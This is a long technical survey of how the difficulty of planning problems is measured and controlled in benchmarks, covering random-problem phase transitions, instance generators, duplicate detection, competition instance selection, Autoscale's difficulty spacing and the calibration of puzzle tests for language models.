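Increasing a parameter of a planning problem can make the problem easier. The clearest evidence comes from randomly generated problems. Tom Bylander found in 1996 that a random problem with few actions almost certainly has no plan, while one with many actions almost certainly has one. Researchers call such a rapid change from unsolvable to solvable a phase transition. Away from the transition, very simple algorithms could nearly always determine whether a plan existed.

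Bylander's algorithms were too simple to solve the problems near the boundary, so Rintanen tested three real planners there. The problems had 20 true-or-false variables, and every action had three preconditions and two effects. Among the solvable ones, difficulty peaked at about 2 or 2.5 actions per variable, depending on how the problems were drawn, and then fell as the number of actions rose. The contrast was sharper with 40 variables. Fast Forward solved only 4.3% of the hardest group within ten minutes, but about 90% of the problems with six actions per variable, which have 240 actions. (Both figures are shares of the problems that a rival planner had solved.)

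A problem with very few actions usually has no plan. One with many actions has so many plans that the planner soon finds one. In between, a plan may exist, but most of the action sequences the planner can try do not reach the goal.

These problems were also tiny, yet with 20 variables and around 40 actions, one of the three planners, LPG, failed on about a tenth of the solvable ones in ten minutes. In slides for the same study, Rintanen noted that researchers had previously obtained hard instances by adding packages and aeroplanes, reaching 2,000 or more variables and 40,000 or more actions. However, random problems lack the regular structure of a delivery network, and Rintanen left open how closely hard problems from real applications resemble random ones.

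Cohen and Beck (2017), in *Problem Difficulty and the Phase Transition in Heuristic Search*, found a similar pattern for greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimated distance to the goal. Its hardest instances lay at the phase transition in an abstract model and in several puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, but the sliding-tile puzzle deviated from the pattern.

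The same effect appears in the more realistic Nomystery domain, where a truck delivers packages on a road map with a fixed supply of fuel and no way to refuel. Nakhost, Hoffmann and Müller, in *Resource-Constrained Planning*, measure how tight such a problem is by C, the starting supply divided by the minimum needed. Suppose a depot has two packages, one for town A and one for town B. The depot is 3 units of fuel from A and 4 from B, and the towns are 2 apart. The minimum is 5 units, going to A and then B.

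| Fuel | C | What the truck can do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | It cannot deliver both packages |
| 5 | 1 | Only the cheapest route works; starting with B leaves it stranded |
| 6 | 1.2 | It can visit the towns in either order |
| 10 | 2 | It can even deliver to A, return to the depot and then deliver to B |

The map, the packages and the number of objects are the same in every row. With ten towns, a truck at C = 1 has to find a route that uses the least possible fuel among a vast number of alternatives, and wasting a single unit makes the goal unreachable. Heuristics that ignore what actions undo are little help here, because driving uses up no fuel in the relaxed problem, so the goal can look reachable when the truck already has too little fuel. Nakhost and colleagues found that existing planners struggled when C was close to 1, and developed a method based on random walks that did better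 on those problems.

A test that increased the fuel supply along with the number of towns could therefore get easier as it got bigger. In *Automatic Instance Generation for Classical Planning*, Torralba, Seipp and Sievers designed their program on the assumption that more packages or locations usually make Nomystery harder, but they assumed nothing about the effect of C.

Even with plenty of fuel, some searches take far longer than others. In a doctoral thesis, Cohen ran greedy search on 1,000 random Nomystery instances at different values of C. At C = 3, but not at C = 1, search effort had a heavy tail, with a few instances taking so much more effort than the rest that the average jumped around as more instances were added. A tester who tries only a few loosely constrained instances may miss the very hard ones, or draw one and get a misleading average.

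### Predicting difficulty without solving the problem

Ranking instances by difficulty before anyone has solved them would be useful. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi tested whether a simple formula could do this in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026). They generated 200 instances in each of seven domains and measured difficulty by the length of the shortest plan. They then compared several predictors on Blocksworld, Logistics and a version of Blocksworld with meaningless names.

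The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Predictor | Blocksworld | Logistics | Renamed Blocksworld | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive heuristic | 0.894 | 0.976 | 0.923 | 0.931 |
| Number of unmet goals | 0.764 | 0.969 | 0.673 | 0.802 |
| Number of objects | 0.764 | 0.544 | 0.662 | 0.657 |
| Neural network trained on other domains | 0.294 | 0.652 | 0.254 | 0.400 |

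The heuristic needed no training and beat the network that Debnath and colleagues built for this task. The language model Qwen 2.5-72B reached a mean of 0.826 when it was shown 20 instances with their plan lengths and asked to rate new ones from 0 to 100. The number of objects did worst on Logistics, where a package already at its destination adds an object but no work. Counting unmet goals did almost as well as the heuristic on Logistics.

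Their formula differs slightly from the standard additive heuristic. An action's cost depends only on its most expensive precondition, while the standard version adds up the costs of all its preconditions. In the truck example, this gives 2 for package 1 and 3 for package 2, for a total of 5 instead of 6.

The instances also had short plans. Debnath and colleagues found the shortest plans by exhaustive search, limited to 12 steps and 5,000 states, and excluded the instances it could not solve. This removed 74 of the 200 Blocksworld instances, and the hardest were the most likely to be excluded. In 15 of the remaining 126, the goal was already true at the start. The result therefore covers plans of up to 12 steps, whereas a 100-block problem can need hundreds.

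A more basic problem is that plan length is only one of the four meanings of "harder". On samples of 60 instances from each version of Blocksworld, Debnath and colleagues also counted how many states a planner examined before finding a solution. The number of objects correlated strongly with this count (0.916 and 0.790), though it had predicted plan length much less well. They did not test the additive heuristic against search effort, so its lead in predicting plan length may not carry over.

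Plan length also poorly predicted which domain would be harder for language models. Debnath and colleagues tested four open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 40 instances from each domain. None solved any Logistics instances, while three solved 30% to 40% of the Blocksworld instances. Yet the median shortest plan, where known, was five steps in Logistics and four in Blocksworld. Qwen 2.5-72B also solved fewer Blocksworld instances when the researchers changed only the names, which doesn't affect plan length.

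## Generating instances

Two tests with the same domain and number of objects can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on how the tester draws the instances. In *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) gave delivery problems to two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. On ordinary random instances, both models' success rates quickly fell to nearly zero as the instances grew. The researchers then drew instances of the same sizes in which a single package, with a vehicle already beside it, had to travel one or two roads. GPT-5.4 mini solved more than 75% of these, and GPT-5.4 nano fewer than 50%.

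The program that draws the instances is called an instance generator. It takes a few parameter values and a random seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so the same values and seed always produce the same file. A Blocksworld generator can work like this:

1. Read the number of blocks and the seed.
2. Give each block a name.
3. Draw a random arrangement of the blocks and write it down as the start.
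4. Draw another arrangement and write it down as the goal.
5. Check that the problem has a solution and that the goal is not already true.

The program must also exclude impossible starts, because nothing in the Blocksworld domain file rules out a block that sits on itself. Akgün, Dang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Instance Generation for Automated Planning*, argue that a program that picked facts at random would almost never produce a valid start. In Floortile, for example, if one tile is above another, the second must be below the first. If a program decided each of these facts by a coin flip on a floor of nine tiles, the two facts would agree half the time for each of the 72 ordered pairs of tiles. The chance that all of them agree would be 1 in 2⁷², or about 1 in 5 × 10²¹. Generators therefore build the start according to rules, which often exist only in the generator's code.

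### Random arrangements that are not equally likely

A generator that produces only valid starting states may still produce some more often than others. Of the 13 arrangements of three blocks, one has every block on the table, six have a tower of two beside a single block, and six have a tower of three. The table shows how often three simple methods produce each kind.

| Method | All on the table | Tower of two | Tower of three |
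|---|---|---|---|
| Give each of the 13 arrangements the same chance | 8% | 46% | 46% |
| Take the blocks in random order and put each on the table or on an existing tower, with equal chances for each place | 17% | 58% | 25% |
| Draw the height of each tower at random, from one up to the number of blocks left | 17% | 50% | 33% |

A programmer in a hurry could easily write either of the last two methods. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, describes a generator that draws tower heights at random. Both produce too few tall towers, which take the most work to unstack.

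Slaney and Thiébaux's program BWSTATES generates Blocks World arrangements, each with the same probability. Their article *Blocks World Revisited* (2001) argues that toy domains fell into disrepute largely because researchers understood them poorly and so ran poor experiments.

One way to get equal chances is to draw the number of towers first. With n blocks, the number of arrangements that have k towers is

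(n! / k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1)

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 of the n − 1 gaps in a row of n blocks. The program draws k with a probability proportional to this number, shuffles the blocks into a row, and cuts the row at k − 1 random gaps. For three blocks, the formula gives 6, 6 and 1 arrangements with one, two and three towers.

Even this method produces some kinds of problem much more often than others. With 100 blocks, the most common number of towers is ten, and 50 towers practically never occur. Müller and colleagues found that the competition's Blocksworld generator tended to produce few towers. Their own generator varied the number much more and scored about nine times as high on their measure of diversity. A tester who wants to know how the number of towers affects a solver should therefore set that number directly. *On the Limit of Language Models as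 Planning Formalizers* (2024) varies the number of both blocks and towers, and spreads its problems evenly over the numbers of blocks.

### Problems with no solution or nothing to solve

If a program shuffles the tiles of a 15-tile sliding puzzle at random, half of the results are unsolvable. Instances of Cavediving, a domain from the 2014 competition, can also be unsolvable. Each diver can enter the cave only once, and some refuse to work after certain others. If Ann refuses to follow Bob and Bob refuses to follow Ann, a task that needs both of them has no solution. When a test includes unsolvable instances, every plan for them is marked wrong, as happened with some river-crossing puzzles in a 2025 study of language models.

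There are several ways to check for this:

- Solve the relaxed problem, in which facts stay true. If it has no solution, the real one has none either. The reverse does not hold. An unsolvable sliding puzzle passes this check because in the relaxed version every square that has once been empty stays empty, so any tile can go anywhere.
- Run a planner. A valid plan settles the question, but as Debnath and colleagues note, a search that runs out of time or memory does not show that the problem is unsolvable. Throwing such instances away also leaves a test made up of problems that suit that planner.
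- Start from the initial state, take random legal actions, and use the state they lead to as the goal. The result is always solvable, but many of the actions undo each other, so the goal may be much closer than the number of actions suggests.
- Use a proof about the domain. Every Blocksworld problem with a legal start and goal is solvable, since the two-stage method always works.

The opposite mistake is to generate a goal that is already true at the start. Seipp, Torralba and Hoffmann, in *PDDL Generators*, describe a Blocksworld generator that takes two random arrangements from BWSTATES and uses only the facts about which block sits on which in the second as the goal. If the second arrangement has every block on the table, the goal is empty and any start satisfies it. With three blocks, the goal is already true in 37 of the 169 possible pairs of start and goal, or 22%. The share falls to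 7% with four blocks and under 2% with five, so the flaw mostly affects small problems.

### The same problem under different names

Swapping the names a and b throughout an instance file produces a different file but the same problem. With three blocks, there are 13 × 13 = 169 pairs of start and goal. Three names can be assigned to three blocks in six ways, so each problem appears six times, except the one with all blocks on the table in both the start and the goal, which appears once because renaming doesn't change it. That leaves 168 / 6 + 1 = 29 different problems. In three of them the goal is identical to the start, so only 26 require any action.

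| Blocks | Pairs of start and goal | Different problems |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 169 | 29 |
| 4 | 5,329 | 228 |
| 5 | 251,001 | 2,111 |

A public test with 100 three-block problems therefore contains at least 71 repeats, so its average score is much less precise than one from 100 different problems. Generating new instances doesn't help at this size, because anyone who has the solutions to the 26 problems can solve every other three-block instance by changing the names. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* used 40,000 Blocksworld samples with three to seven blocks and notes that the simpler combinations run out. An equal split would need 8,000 samples for each number of blocks, more than all the start-goal pairs that exist for three or four blocks.

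Two problem files can differ only in the names of their blocks, and comparing their text will not reveal this. For a few blocks, a program can try every renaming of each problem and keep the version that comes first alphabetically. The two problems are the same if these versions match. Ten blocks have about 3.6 million renamings, so for larger instances it is better to represent each problem as a graph and use software that tests whether two graphs have the same structure.

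Object names can also contain information that a model should have to work out. In Visitall, a domain about visiting the squares of a grid, the names include coordinates, such as `loc-x1-y2`. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) reports that PlanGPT, a model trained to write plans, failed completely once the squares had random names. This was a single renaming, but the result suggests that the model relied on the coordinates instead of the facts about which squares are connected.

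### Why random splits leak

Researchers who train a model on generated problems usually shuffle them and set some aside for testing. Katz, Kokel and colleagues warn in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (2025) that this may not work with PDDL generators, because a test problem can be a renamed copy of a training problem. Suppose a researcher sets aside 34 of the 169 pairs of initial and goal states for three blocks. A test problem normally has five renamed copies, and the chance that all five are also in the test set is about 1 in 4,400, so nearly every test problem has a copy in the training set.

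Some researchers train on small instances and test on larger ones instead. Katz and colleagues show how this can fail too. Suppose a researcher trains on problems with three to seven blocks and tests on problems with up to 20, but keeps only those with plans of at most ten steps. Moving a block takes two actions, so no plan moves more than five blocks, and at least 15 blocks in a 20-block problem stay where they are. Such a test can show whether the model ignores irrelevant blocks, but not whether it can make longer plans than it has seen. Splitting by the length of the shortest plan avoids this particular mistake.

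### The public generators

Testers rarely need to write a generator for a well-known domain. The collection by Seipp and colleagues covers 60 domains, counting variants. Its documentation lists the parameters of most generators and, for some, the values that competition organisers used. The Childsnack generator, for example, takes a seed, the numbers of children and trays, the share of children who cannot eat gluten, and a ratio that has always been 1.3 in the competition. Instances for optimal planners had 6 to 15 children, and those for satisficing planners had up to 24.

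In the same collection, the documented command for Blocksworld has no seed, so the command alone is not enough to recreate an instance. The generator for Crewplanning, a domain from 2008, does not currently run because part of its source code is missing. It is therefore safer to keep the instance files as well as the code.

New domains need new generators, and language models can now write them. Müller and colleagues gave a model the domain file, a program that checks whether a start and goal are legal, and optional extra conditions. Their system ran the model's generator 200 times, reported the errors and the variety of the instances to the model, and asked for a better version, repeating this for up to ten minutes. GPT-5.4 nano produced the chosen generators for nine of the ten domains in the 2023 learning track, and the larger GPT-5.4 mini produced the one for Sokoban. During testing,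 every instance from these generators passed all the checks, and the whole experiment cost about $4. However, the solvability check was only the relaxed one. The Floortile generator also always put a single robot on the floor, and its instances were 42% less diverse than those of the competition's generator.

### How the 2014 organisers selected instances

A generator can produce far more instances than a competition can use. Choosing parameter values so that difficulty rises evenly is a problem of its own, and Torralba and colleagues wrote their program to automate it. In 2014, the organisers used the entrants themselves. Vallati, Chrpa and McCluskey, in *What you always wanted to know about the deterministic part*, explain how they picked 20 instances for each domain:

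1. Choose the sizes, based on the larger instances of earlier competitions or, for new domains, on what six well-known planners could solve.
2. Generate 30 to 50 instances.
3. Run all the competing planners on them, with the planners' names hidden.
4. Sort the instances by how many planners solved them.
5. Pick the hardest set of 20 for which at most 80% of the planners solve everything, at most 80% solve nothing, and the best planner's lead over the second is below 50%.

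If no set met these conditions, they started again with other sizes. In the International Planning Competition's *Competition Benchmarks*, the organisers gave a looser rule, that some planner should solve about 10 to 20 of the instances. Someone who followed only that description could end up with a different test.

The organisers saw no alternative to running planners, because nobody knew in general which features make a planning instance hard. Vallati and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be strongly biased toward the planners that took part. The limit on the leader's advantage also meant that if one planner had found a much better way to solve a domain, the organisers would have rejected exactly the instances that showed it. The method suits a contest that has to rank its entrants, but the resulting scores do not show how often a planner solves a typical instance. The SAT competition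 judged difficulty with five strong solvers from the previous edition. This keeps the current entrants' results out of the selection, but the selection still depends on which five solvers were used.

### Searching for informative instances

AutoIG, a system by Dang, Akgün and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Generating Informative Benchmark Instances*, searches for useful instances automatically. They built it for constraint programming, in which a solver looks for values that satisfy a set of rules. A user supplies a description of the problem, a generator with adjustable parameters, and one or two solvers. With one solver, AutoIG looks for instances that take it neither too little nor too much time. With two, it looks for instances that are easy for one and hard for the other. It works in rounds:

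1. Choose several settings of the generator's parameters.
2. Generate instances from each setting, never the same one twice.
3. Run the solver and give each instance a penalty, which is −1 if the solving time falls in the chosen range and 0 if the instance is too easy or too hard. A setting that cannot produce any instance gets an infinite penalty and drops out.
4. Remove the worst settings with a statistical test, and draw new ones based on the survivors.

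When AutoIG compares two solvers, the penalty depends on the ratio of their scores. If the favoured solver scores 0.8 and the other 0.2, the penalty is −4. Dang and colleagues tested it on five problems from a constraint solver competition and found groups of instances on which a solver did much better or worse than its average.

These instances show where two solvers differ, but a test made up of them is weak evidence of which is better overall, because AutoIG looked for cases that favour one of them. Using it to test language models would also take a lot of computation, since each candidate instance would need several runs of the model. A planner could replace the model during the search, but instances that are hard for a planner are often easy for a language model.

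### A dataset of 14,714 problems

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, generated 14,714 problems in 11 domains to train models that grade each step of another model's reasoning. Adding objects allows more problems but also leads to longer plans, and they left out very long plans because language models handle them badly, which limited how many problems they could make. Sokoban yielded only 437 problems, whose shortest plans averaged 14.25 steps, while Spanner yielded 3,563, whose shortest plans averaged 7.87. The mean over all domains was about eight steps, so the dataset is of little use for testing long plans.

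They also had few examples of actions that make the goal unreachable, because several of the domains stay solvable from almost any state. For testing, they set aside 10% of the problems from ten domains and all of the eleventh, Rooms. Four models trained on the dataset had to find the first wrong step in a solution. Two did about as well on Rooms as on the other ten domains, but the other two scored 10 and 15 points lower on Rooms, a weakness that testing only on familiar domains would have missed.

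### What a puzzle test should publish

Someone who creates a puzzle test for language models should publish enough for others to make more problems of the same kind:

- The generator: its code and the instance files, with the rules for a legal start and goal written out separately.
- The parameter distributions: for example, "5 to 30 blocks, 40 problems for each number, every arrangement equally likely, and a goal that fixes the place of every block".
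- The seeds: these can stay secret until the results are out, to keep the problems out of training data. The organisers of the 2000 competition did something similar when they gave entrants the Blocksworld generator in advance and later used it to produce the test problems.
- The solvability check: the method, how many instances it rejected, and how many it could not settle.
- The duplicate check: how many problems remain after merging renamed copies, and how many of those match published ones. In the standard Tower of Hanoi, where a whole tower moves from one peg to another, there is only one problem for each number of discs. Repeating it shows how consistent a model is, but not how well it would do on other problems of the same size.

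## Spacing instances by difficulty

Badly spaced instances can hide differences between solvers. Torralba and colleagues compared LAMA with two planners from the 2018 competition, Dual-BFWS and OLCFF, on four domains, first using the old competition instances and then new ones with more evenly spaced difficulty.

| Domain | Instances, old → new | Solved by LAMA, old → new | Solved by Dual-BFWS, old → new | Solved by OLCFF, old → new |
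|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 5 → 30 | 5 → 17 | 5 → 14 | 5 → 16 |
| Driverlog | 20 → 30 | 20 → 15 | 20 → 10 | 20 → 25 |
| Rovers | 40 → 30 | 40 → 30 | 40 → 23 | 40 → 28 |
| Snake | 20 → 30 | 5 → 6 | 15 → 19 | 12 → 16 |
| Total | 85 → 120 | 70 → 68 | 80 → 66 | 77 → 85 |

Dual-BFWS has the highest total on the old instances, and no other planner beats it in any domain. But all three planners solve every old instance in Grid, Driverlog and Rovers, so the ranking depends entirely on 20 Snake instances. OLCFF leads on the new instances, mainly because of Driverlog, where the old instances could not have shown any difference between the planners. Four domains are still too few to show which planner is best.

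This is a ceiling effect, in which the test is too easy to separate the solvers, while in a floor effect it is too hard. Torralba and colleagues cite a case from Childsnack in which researchers doubled the number of states their planner examined per second, but the score did not change because no planner solved any instance.

### How far apart the instances can be

Suppose planner A takes C times as long on each instance as on the one before, so that instance x takes it Cˣ seconds. Planner B is K times as fast on everything. If the hardest instance that A solves takes it T seconds, A needs C × T seconds for the next one, which is over the time limit. B needs

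C × T / K

seconds for it. If K is at least C, this is no more than T, so B solves the instance and scores higher. If K is smaller than C, B may fail too.

For example, suppose difficulty triples at each step (C = 3), B is twice as fast as A (K = 2), and the time limit is 300 seconds. If A's last solved instance took 250 seconds, the next would take A 750 seconds and B 375, so both planners would fail and their scores would tie. If difficulty had only doubled, the next instance would have taken A 500 seconds and B 250, and B would have scored one more point than A.

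When the steps are too large, A and B may tie, depending on where the limit falls. In this idealised setting, if B is K times as fast as A and each instance takes C times as long to solve as the one before, B solves log K / log C more instances on average. If B is twice as fast, it solves an average of 1.7 more instances with steps of 1.5, one more with steps of 2, and 0.3 more with steps of 10.

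In Barman, a domain about mixing drinks, the 2011 set came in groups of four or seven equally hard instances, and solving times rose about tenfold from one group to the next.

Very small steps cover too narrow a range of difficulty. Thirty instances span a 128,000-fold range of solving times if each step multiplies the time by 1.5, but only a 16-fold range if each step multiplies it by 1.1. Many planners would solve either all or none of the instances in the narrower range. Torralba and colleagues aim for steps of 1.5 to 2, although real solving times rise less regularly.

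### How Autoscale chooses the settings

Torralba and colleagues wrote a program, Autoscale, to find such a spacing. They wanted the instances to reveal differences between current planners, not favour the planners used to choose them, and keep to the spirit of the domain. In Barman, for example, adding cocktails makes more sense than giving each cocktail over 100 ingredients, even if the extra ingredients separate planners better.

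The aims conflict because measuring difficulty requires running planners, and the choice of planners can bias the test. Torralba and colleagues adopted five rules to limit this bias.

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Consider only the fastest planner on each instance | A large family of similar planners would otherwise dominate the choice |
| Include easy instances, unsolved ones, and small steps between them | Real differences then show up in the scores |
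| Choose settings for the instance generator, not particular instances | The choice cannot exploit lucky or odd instances |
| Arrange the settings in sequences | People can see what is growing, and the sequence can continue past what any planner solves |
| Let the domain's designer limit the settings | Which problems are interesting is a human judgement |

Autoscale also runs a weak baseline planner to make sure that some instances are easy, because the fastest planner's time does not show whether weaker planners can solve an instance.

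The rule of picking settings rather than individual instances matters most for avoiding bias. A program that picked individual Nomystery instances might choose ones in which every package happens to go to the same town, just because their solving times are evenly spaced. Autoscale instead picks settings, such as 8 locations and 13 packages, and then generates the final test with a new random seed. One drawback is that instances with the same settings can differ greatly in difficulty, so Autoscale tries three per setting and relies on the variation to balance out over a sequence.

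A linear parameter, such as the number of packages, starts at one value and grows by a constant amount with each instance. For agile planners on Nomystery, Autoscale started with 5 locations and 9 packages, then added 1 location and 1.4 packages each time, rounding the totals down. The sequence begins (5, 9), (6, 10), (7, 11), (8, 13), (9, 14). An enumerated parameter stays fixed within a sequence. The fuel ratio in Nomystery is enumerated because more fuel can make a problem easier.

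If a grid's width and height both grow steadily, the number of squares grows quadratically. The designer therefore lists the grid sizes in order of area, and Autoscale moves along the list.

To compare candidate sequences, Autoscale runs the planners for up to 180 seconds per instance. It takes the first five instances that need more than 5 seconds on average and gives each step between them a penalty. If r is the longer solving time divided by the shorter one, the penalty is:

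- 0 if r is between 1.5 and 2
- 3 − 2r if r is below 1.5
- 1 − 2/r if r is above 2
- 2 if the planners run out of time

Solving times of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds get no penalty. Times of 10, 10, 30 and 60 seconds followed by a timeout get a penalty of 1 + 0.33 + 0 + 2 = 3.33. Autoscale also adds a penalty of 1 for every solved instance beyond the twentieth, and discards a sequence if its first three instances take more than 10, 60 and 180 seconds. Torralba and colleagues call the exact formula arbitrary, and the important property is that smooth sequences score best.

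Autoscale then assembles 30 instances from the best sequences. The baseline must solve at least one of them within 30 seconds, and preferably two to six. The best planners should solve 8 to 15 within 180 seconds. Each sequence should end with an instance that would take 18,000 to 180,000 seconds, or 10 to 100 times the usual half-hour limit. Autoscale estimates these times from how quickly solving times grew on the easier instances, without running planners for that long.

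### Testing the new instances on later planners

A test tuned to current planners might be useless for later ones. To check this, Torralba and colleagues let Autoscale use only planners available by 2014, then ran eight planners from 2018 on the instances it generated. They used 26 domains, with separate instances for optimal and agile planners. In each domain they counted how many of the 28 pairs of planners had different scores, for a total of 728 comparisons per setting.

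| Setting | Pairs separated by old instances | Pairs separated by new instances | Domains where the new set did better / equally / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile | 294 | 588 | 24 / 2 / 0 |
| Optimal | 567 | 598 | 12 / 5 / 9 |

The new instances improved comparisons most among agile planners, because the old instances had become too easy for them. In Blocksworld, all eight solved all 35 old instances, while the new ones separated 26 of the 28 pairs of planners. Many old instances were still hard for optimal planners, so there was less room for improvement.

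The new set did worst in Openstacks in the optimal setting, where it separated 7 pairs of planners, down from 24 with the old set. The old set had 70 instances and the new one had 30. SymBA*, a 2014 planner that did much better in this domain than any of the 2018 planners, could not solve ten of those 30. The other 20 had to cover the same range of difficulty as the old 70, and most planners solved exactly six. Transport, which also went from 70 instances to 30, lost eight separated pairs. In Miconic, the lift domain, the new set did not help separate the agile planners either, because all eight solved every instance in both sets.

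The count of separated pairs treats a difference of 15 to 16 the same as one of 5 to 25, even though a new random seed might reverse the smaller difference. The results therefore show that the new instances are more sensitive, but not that every difference they produce is real.

### Tests that no longer separate the best models

Tests of language models run into the same ceiling. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues that a model has to fix. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, defined the effective size of a test for a set S of systems as the number of tasks that some of them solve and others do not:

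n_eff(S) = |{i : 0 < solved_S(i) < |S|}|

where solved_S(i) is the number of systems in S that solve task i.

| Systems compared | Tasks all of them solve | Tasks none of them solves | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |

Among the top 30 systems, none of the 29 pairs of neighbours in the ranking differed significantly. On a larger version of the test, with 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

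Liu and colleagues also found that the tasks that didn't help compare the top ten systems were better than the others at separating weak systems from strong ones across the whole leaderboard. A tester who deleted them could no longer measure weaker models. The unsolved tasks are also useless today, but they may separate future models if they can be solved.

Tasks that a model almost always or almost never solves give little information about its ability. In test theory, this information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of solving the task. The product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so one task at 50% gives about as much information as 25 tasks at 99%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this principle to tests of language models, where a question is most informative if its difficulty is close to the model's ability.

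### Success curves in place of averages

A language model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so its performance at each problem size is a probability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define a success curve p(t), the probability that a system solves a random task of difficulty t. The difficulty at which the curve crosses 50% summarises the system's ability. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, uses this approach for software tasks, where t is the time a human professional takes to complete the task.

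The usual curve is logistic, which means that the logarithm of p/(1 − p) falls in a straight line as difficulty rises. Here is an invented example for Blocksworld, in which model A reaches 50% at 20 blocks and model B at 24:

| Blocks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 88% |
| 24 | 12% | 50% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% |

A test with only 10 and 40 blocks gives both models an average of about 50%, a tie like the one at 300 seconds. More problems at those two sizes would not separate the models, so the tester needs sizes in between.

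Real tests have such gaps. According to *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved all five "normal" instances and none of the five "hard" ones in the puzzles Tents, Lightup, Keen and Dominosa. These results don't show where between the two levels its success rate drops. Five instances per level are also too few to estimate that rate well, because a model with a true success rate of 55% would solve all five about one time in 20. On Solo, another puzzle, GPT-5 scored 5, 0, 5 and 4 out of five as the difficulty rose. Its answers at the second level were shorter than at the first, which suggests that something other than difficulty caused the failures.

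Repeating the same problem is less useful than drawing a new one. If two attempts at one problem have correlation ρ, then k attempts are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used 20 problems per setting and, for one of its measures, ran each five times. With a correlation of 0.5, those 100 attempts would be worth about 33.

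The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) found that its logistic fit was very sensitive to results on very easy tasks, where a few failures flatten the whole curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% point by up to 35% and raised the 80% point by up to 100%. By contrast, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted an exponential curve to 22 models' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems and got 50% points close to those from a logistic curve.

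Equal steps on the tester's scale may not be equal increases in difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The number of blocks could be just as uneven a measure of difficulty.

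### Tokens as a measure of cost

The closest equivalent of a planner's running time is the number of tokens (small pieces of text) a model produces while working on a problem. In Keen, GPT-5 used on average 2,319, 5,098, 13,840 and 40,030 tokens at the four levels. The count more than doubles at each step, so Autoscale's rule would require extra levels in between.

In another puzzle, Galaxies, the average token counts were 8,991, 21,186, 17,833 and 5,402, while the number of solved instances fell from five to two and then to zero. A planner that cannot solve a problem often keeps searching until its time runs out, but a language model can stop early and give a wrong answer. Token counts are therefore a plausible guide to spacing only at sizes where the model still succeeds. This use of token counts is an inference from the planning work, and the tests below set or check their levels by other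 means.

### Calibrating puzzles on a reference model

The closest counterpart to Autoscale for language models is *NOLLI*, a set of 15 types of puzzle in English and Korean. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) chose Gemini 3 Flash as a reference model and adjusted each puzzle generator until the model solved 75% of the easy instances, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones, within 10 percentage points. They used 100 instances per level.

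Like Autoscale, this method selects settings rather than instances. When Choi and colleagues generated new instances for 24 combinations of puzzle and level, 20 stayed within the target range and the other four missed it by at most 7 points. Some drift is expected, because a measured rate near 50% on 100 instances has a standard error of 5 points, and because anyone who stops adjusting as soon as the result looks right will sometimes stop on a result that was right by chance.

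The order of difficulty mostly carried over to other models. Excluding three models that solved under 3% overall, accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and puzzle type. Puzzle size was a poor guide to difficulty and did not grow from easy to hard in 7 of the 15 types. One type asks for the Korean word for a relative described by a chain of family relations. From easy to hard, the chains shrank from four or five links to two or three, but the number of irrelevant remarks rose from 15 to 112, and the reference model's accuracy fell from 77% to 31%.

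Unlike Autoscale, NOLLI relies on one mid-range model and has no level intended to be too hard for every current model. GPT-5.5 averaged 84.9% on NOLLI, which leaves little room to measure better models.

Other tests set their levels by judgement. *Agentick* (2026) has four levels for 37 tasks in which an agent acts step by step, and checked them on four agents. Average success fell from 55% to 33%, 22% and 17%, so the levels are in the right order but unevenly spaced, with a first drop of about 22 points and a last drop of about 5. *Reasoning Core* (2026), whose problems include PDDL planning, allows finer steps. Each of its generators is controlled by a single adjustable number and randomly rounds quantities that must be whole. A setting of 4.3 blocks, for example, could produce four blocks 70% of the time and five 30% of the time.

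### Calibrating by a solver's workload

A tester can also measure difficulty without running any language model. Xu, Wang and Meng (2026) did this in *AlgoWorlds* for ten types of optimisation problem, in which an agent gathers data through tools and must then submit the best possible decision. Their generators have separate controls for size and structure. In Fleet Dispatch, size means the numbers of jobs and vehicles. Structure means which vehicles may take which jobs, how jobs compete for space, and the fixed cost of using each vehicle.

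An instance with ten jobs in one type of problem is not comparable in difficulty to one with ten stations in another, so Xu and colleagues ran an exact algorithm on every instance and counted its basic operations. They used this count to define four levels. A level 4 instance takes at least 128 times as many operations as a level 1 instance, but the models' success rates barely changed across the levels.

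| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 41.1% | 32.2% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.2% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.1% | 36.1% | 27.2% | 30.0% |

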